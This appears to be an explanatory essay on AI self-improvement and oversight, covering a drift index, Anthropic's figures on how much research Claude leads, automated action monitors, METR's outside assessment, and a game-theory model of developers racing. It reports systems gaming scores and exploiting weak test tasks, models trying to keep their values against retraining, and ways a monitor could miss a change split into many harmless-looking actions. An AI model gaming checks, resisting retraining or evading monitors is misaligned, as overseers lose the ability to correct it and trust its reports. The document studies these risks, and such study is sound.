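The clean benchmark gave the system no reason to remove the instruction, presumably because code that skips the check works just as well when nobody attacks it. An overseer who discovers a contaminated test therefore has to correct the test and also look for what the system learned from it. Pu and colleagues also cite work by Song and colleagues in which the score used to decide whether to accept changes rose while an outside measure of correctness fell. Moser and colleagues had constructed a series of changes with this pattern to prove that such drift was possible.

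### Putting a number on drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose measuring drift directly and stopping when it passes a limit. Their index compares a model's current answer with its first one in four ways:

drift = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.12 × change in vocabulary + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.29 × change in the overall distribution of answers

A program estimates each change on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate the change in meaning, it converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content and measures the angle between them. The researchers chose the weights and the limit, 0.44, to match human judgements of drift on a small set of practice tasks. The process also stops if an answer breaks all its constraints, if a fall in quality becomes too likely, or if quality has stopped changing.

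In a test of this method, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, revised its answers to 189 tasks up to 20 times each. Quality rose by 18.3% on coding, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on questions that test truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35. The coding and mathematics answers broke none of the constraints. The truthfulness answers broke them 170 times, and in 91 of those cases the model had made something up.

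The researchers expect that a system without the safeguards would drift more, but they argue for this instead of measuring it, so it is hard to tell how much the safeguards contributed. The paper is also inconsistent about basic facts. It gives the share of tasks on which the answers settled down as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the number of practice tasks as both 6 and 18. The model's parameters never changed, so the experiment is more about repeatedly revising answers than about self-modification.

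The index also doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. Suppose a model reorganises a program without changing what it does. The four changes might be 0.05, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, which gives a drift of 0.34. If the model inserts the word "not" into a long medical answer, the changes might be 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.02, for a drift of about 0.01, even though this edit could kill someone. Correcting a wrong answer counts as drift too. And because the index measures distance from the first model, it can't detect a fault that model already had, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. It could still be useful as an alarm to show an overseer where to look.

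### The parts that stayed fixed

An agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its language model, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for future work because training is expensive. Because the model stays frozen, the old and new versions of an agent differ in their tools, instructions and working methods but share the same parameters, which hold most of a language model's abilities and dispositions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would pass its goals to a new model, or how it could judge a successor that reasons much better than it does. Changing the parameters also brings risks that these designs exclude. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that further training can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless. In other experiments, researchers tell language models that their developers will retrain them, then look for attempts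 by the models to keep their present values. The developers choose the change in those experiments, so the model doesn't have to judge one of its own.

The scoring was fixed as well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that this makes their experiments safer and more stable but limits how much of itself a hyperagent can modify. Their programs ran in isolated environments, without access to the final test tasks. Those restrictions keep an agent from copying the answers, but it can still exploit weaknesses in the tasks it trains on.

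In all these experiments, people could still judge the results. They could read the edit that removed the log markers, they had written the rules about permissions, and they had expert grades for the mathematics solutions. Paper review comes closest to a task without a right answer. The researchers scored agents on it by how often they agreed with the conference's decisions, so an agent with better judgement than the reviewers would have lost points whenever it correctly disagreed with a decision.

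## Who decides on changes at AI developers

In the laboratory experiments, programs rewrote themselves without a person approving each edit. The companies that build the leading models say people still direct such work, although AI systems do more and more of it. Pu and colleagues divide a change into four stages: finding a weakness, proposing a fix, evaluating the fix and applying it. A system can do most of the work at every stage while a person keeps the right to reject the change, so a company's report of how much work its AI does doesn't show who decides.

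### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic released detailed figures in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. For the first of these, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and the results for August, from which these shares follow:

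| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than AL3, or nothing | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything from finding the problem to deploying the solution | None |

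In February the share at AL4 had been below 1%. Anthropic says Claude has not reached AL5 in any area it measured. No developer is known to have let a deployed system decide alone on its successor.

Anthropic based the measurement on Slack messages and other internal work records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A modest bias would matter. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4 and the rater mistakes one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4, a measured AL4 share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 19%.

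But a constant bias of that size can't explain the rise since February. It would have pushed the February figure above 1% too, unless Claude was then collaborating on less than a tenth of the work. So the evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the level, provided the record-keeping and rating were consistent across both months.

Even an accurate share would not show how good the supervision is. A person who supervises an AL4 task may study the result for a day or approve it in a minute. It would help to know how often supervisors reject what Claude produces and how often those rejections are correct, since asking supervisors is useful only if they err less often than the system does.

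### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases

Most of the checking at Anthropic is automated too. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000.

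A second system examines what the agents have already done. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that the agents produce 50 to 100 million a week, or one to two million for each case that reaches a person by this route. Supervisors also see some of their own agents' work, but the companywide check depends almost entirely on automated reviewers to pick out the cases that people should see.

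The low rate of blocked actions could mean that Anthropic's agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of their misbehaviour. Planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor stops would help to distinguish these explanations. Because the monitor judges actions, it could also miss a self-modification made up of a thousand actions that each look harmless. Anthropic says it designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

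People are becoming the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, from an Anthropic study, that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An agent that never had to wait could then finish the same work in a fifth of the time.

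Some of that waiting probably happens only because a person is in a meeting. Still, it gives a developer a strong commercial reason to remove approvals, which grows stronger as the agents get faster. Approvals that seldom change anything will seem the obvious ones to drop. But a reviewer might change nothing either because the proposals are good or because the reviewer can't see what is wrong with them, and dropping the approval does little harm only in the first case.

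### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access to internal benchmark scores and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

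Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup comes mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that this will change soon. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. However, it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its present view.

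Staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may well overestimate their own gains. It could still be consistent with the work as a whole going only twice as fast. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest went no faster, the whole would take about half as long, and the part that hadn't sped up would take about 91% of that time. If that part includes deciding which changes to accept, a developer in a hurry would look there next for ways to save time.

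Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

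METR and Anthropic differ on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold that the company set itself for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* records that METR also thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration in AI development.

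METR and Anthropic had disagreed before. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risks. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also objected that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

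Anthropic chose the threshold, collected the evidence and judged whether its models had crossed it. METR could see the evidence and publish a disagreement. But an overseer must be able to reject a change, and only Anthropic had that power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations continuing access to its internal systems and data. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents, which should make a mistaken judgement easier to notice, but they would not make the decisions themselves.

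### When the AI does the research

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

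A system can complete a well-defined task and still do poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The original authors rejected both pieces of research, and a further run on one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

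Two cases can't establish a failure rate. Even if authors rejected only 22% of such work, they would reject two out of two about 5% of the time. The authors had also worked on the same questions, and may have preferred their own approach. But their knowledge made the check possible, because a reviewer who had never thought about the questions might have seen working code and a finished paper and accepted both.

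The problem is worse when the research is about alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people will find such work hard to check. For example, an AI might propose a new training method and report that it makes successors more honest. Reviewers can repeat its experiments and confirm that the successors give honest answers on the tests. But the method is also supposed to keep successors honest when they are more capable and nobody can verify their answers, and the tests don't show whether it does. Reviewers can check an ordinary engineering change, such as a faster sorting routine, by its results.

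Conitzer thinks running automated alignment research alongside recursive self-improvement would be better than having none, but he compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in American football. He points out that in the past two years leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. People noticed those failures because they were still involved. If self-improvement is fast, they might not have time to notice new ones, even if the AI tried to help them keep up.

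### Conditions for starting

People deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement need some idea of what would make it acceptable. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group on this question at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group was supposed to list specific, achievable conditions for going ahead. One person assigned to it couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The rest were sceptical but filled a spreadsheet over two sessions.

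The conditions had little in common. Some participants wanted to reduce cybersecurity weaknesses first, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. Another condition was that the resulting AI wouldn't send out space probes and take over most of the universe, and Conitzer doesn't think it was a joke.

Part of the trouble was that members meant different things by recursive self-improvement. If it includes any process in which AI helps people create the next model faster, it seems to have begun already. Under another definition, people only supply hardware or approve each step, and the AI does everything else. Those people could end up like the judge in Conitzer's bail example, with a right to refuse that they seldom use.

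Conitzer thinks the deeper disagreement was over what the process would produce if it didn't stall. Some people imagined a much stronger version of present AI that breaks into computers and proves theorems but mostly stays in the digital world. Others imagined systems that run factories and build robots while still reasoning in terms people can follow. In the most extreme picture, the AI thinks in concepts people can't grasp. Better cybersecurity is a sensible precaution in the first case but does very little in the last. Conitzer doesn't know how one would argue that the second outcome is likely and the third isn't, and he wants people to be able to think clearly about such questions before anyone proceeds.

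### A game between two developers

Some people at the event saw the decision as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by starting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither started. Others disputed this. To find out who was right, Conitzer let the expected harm in his two-player game, 1.5 in the earlier example, take any value r. The benefit of starting is still 1. If the harms add up, the payoffs to you are:

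| | Other starts | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You refrain | −r | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, starting changes your payoff by 1 − r, so starting is better for you if r is below 1. When both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is negative if r is above one half. So the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between one half and 1. For example, at r = 3/4 both players start and each loses 1/2, while at r = 1/4 both start and both gain.

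If a second attempt adds no risk, the payoff when both start is 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. If r is below 1, both players start and gain. If r is above 1, each should do what the other does, as in the earlier example, because once one has started, the risk is already there.

Conitzer suspects that the truth lies somewhere in between. Suppose a second attempt adds a fraction s of the first one's harm. Following the other player then brings a net gain of 1 − sr. At r = 3/2, a player who would never go first should still follow if s is less than two-thirds. The case for joining a race depends heavily on how much the risks overlap, which nobody has measured.

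The choice also depends on how sure you are that the other player will start. If the risks overlap completely and the other player starts with probability q, starting is worth 1 − r to you and refraining is worth −rq. Refraining is better unless q is above one third when r = 3/2, or above 90% when r = 10. So "they will do it anyway" is a weak reason to start something very dangerous unless you are almost certain that they will.

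But a single optimistic developer can undo the good outcome. If one developer believes r is 1/4, it will start regardless. A second developer that correctly puts r at 3/2, and thinks the risks overlap completely, should then start too.

Conitzer compares this version of the game to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one neighbour will light them anyway, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark. He thinks habit might lead people into this absurd position. The neighbours used to light tiny candles, which did no damage, and they still expect each other to light candles after the shops start selling only large ones. AI developers are likewise used to everyone pushing ahead. He thinks they should be able to coordinate on the safer choice, as the neighbours should.

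The model treats the start of recursive self-improvement as the press of a button, which Conitzer admits is mostly a convenience. Claude's share of AL4 work rose from below 1% to 26% in six months, and no particular percentage in that range marks the start. Conitzer suggests that people could make starting a definite decision by agreeing on a red line. Somebody would still have to judge whether a developer had crossed it, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about a threshold that Anthropic wrote itself.
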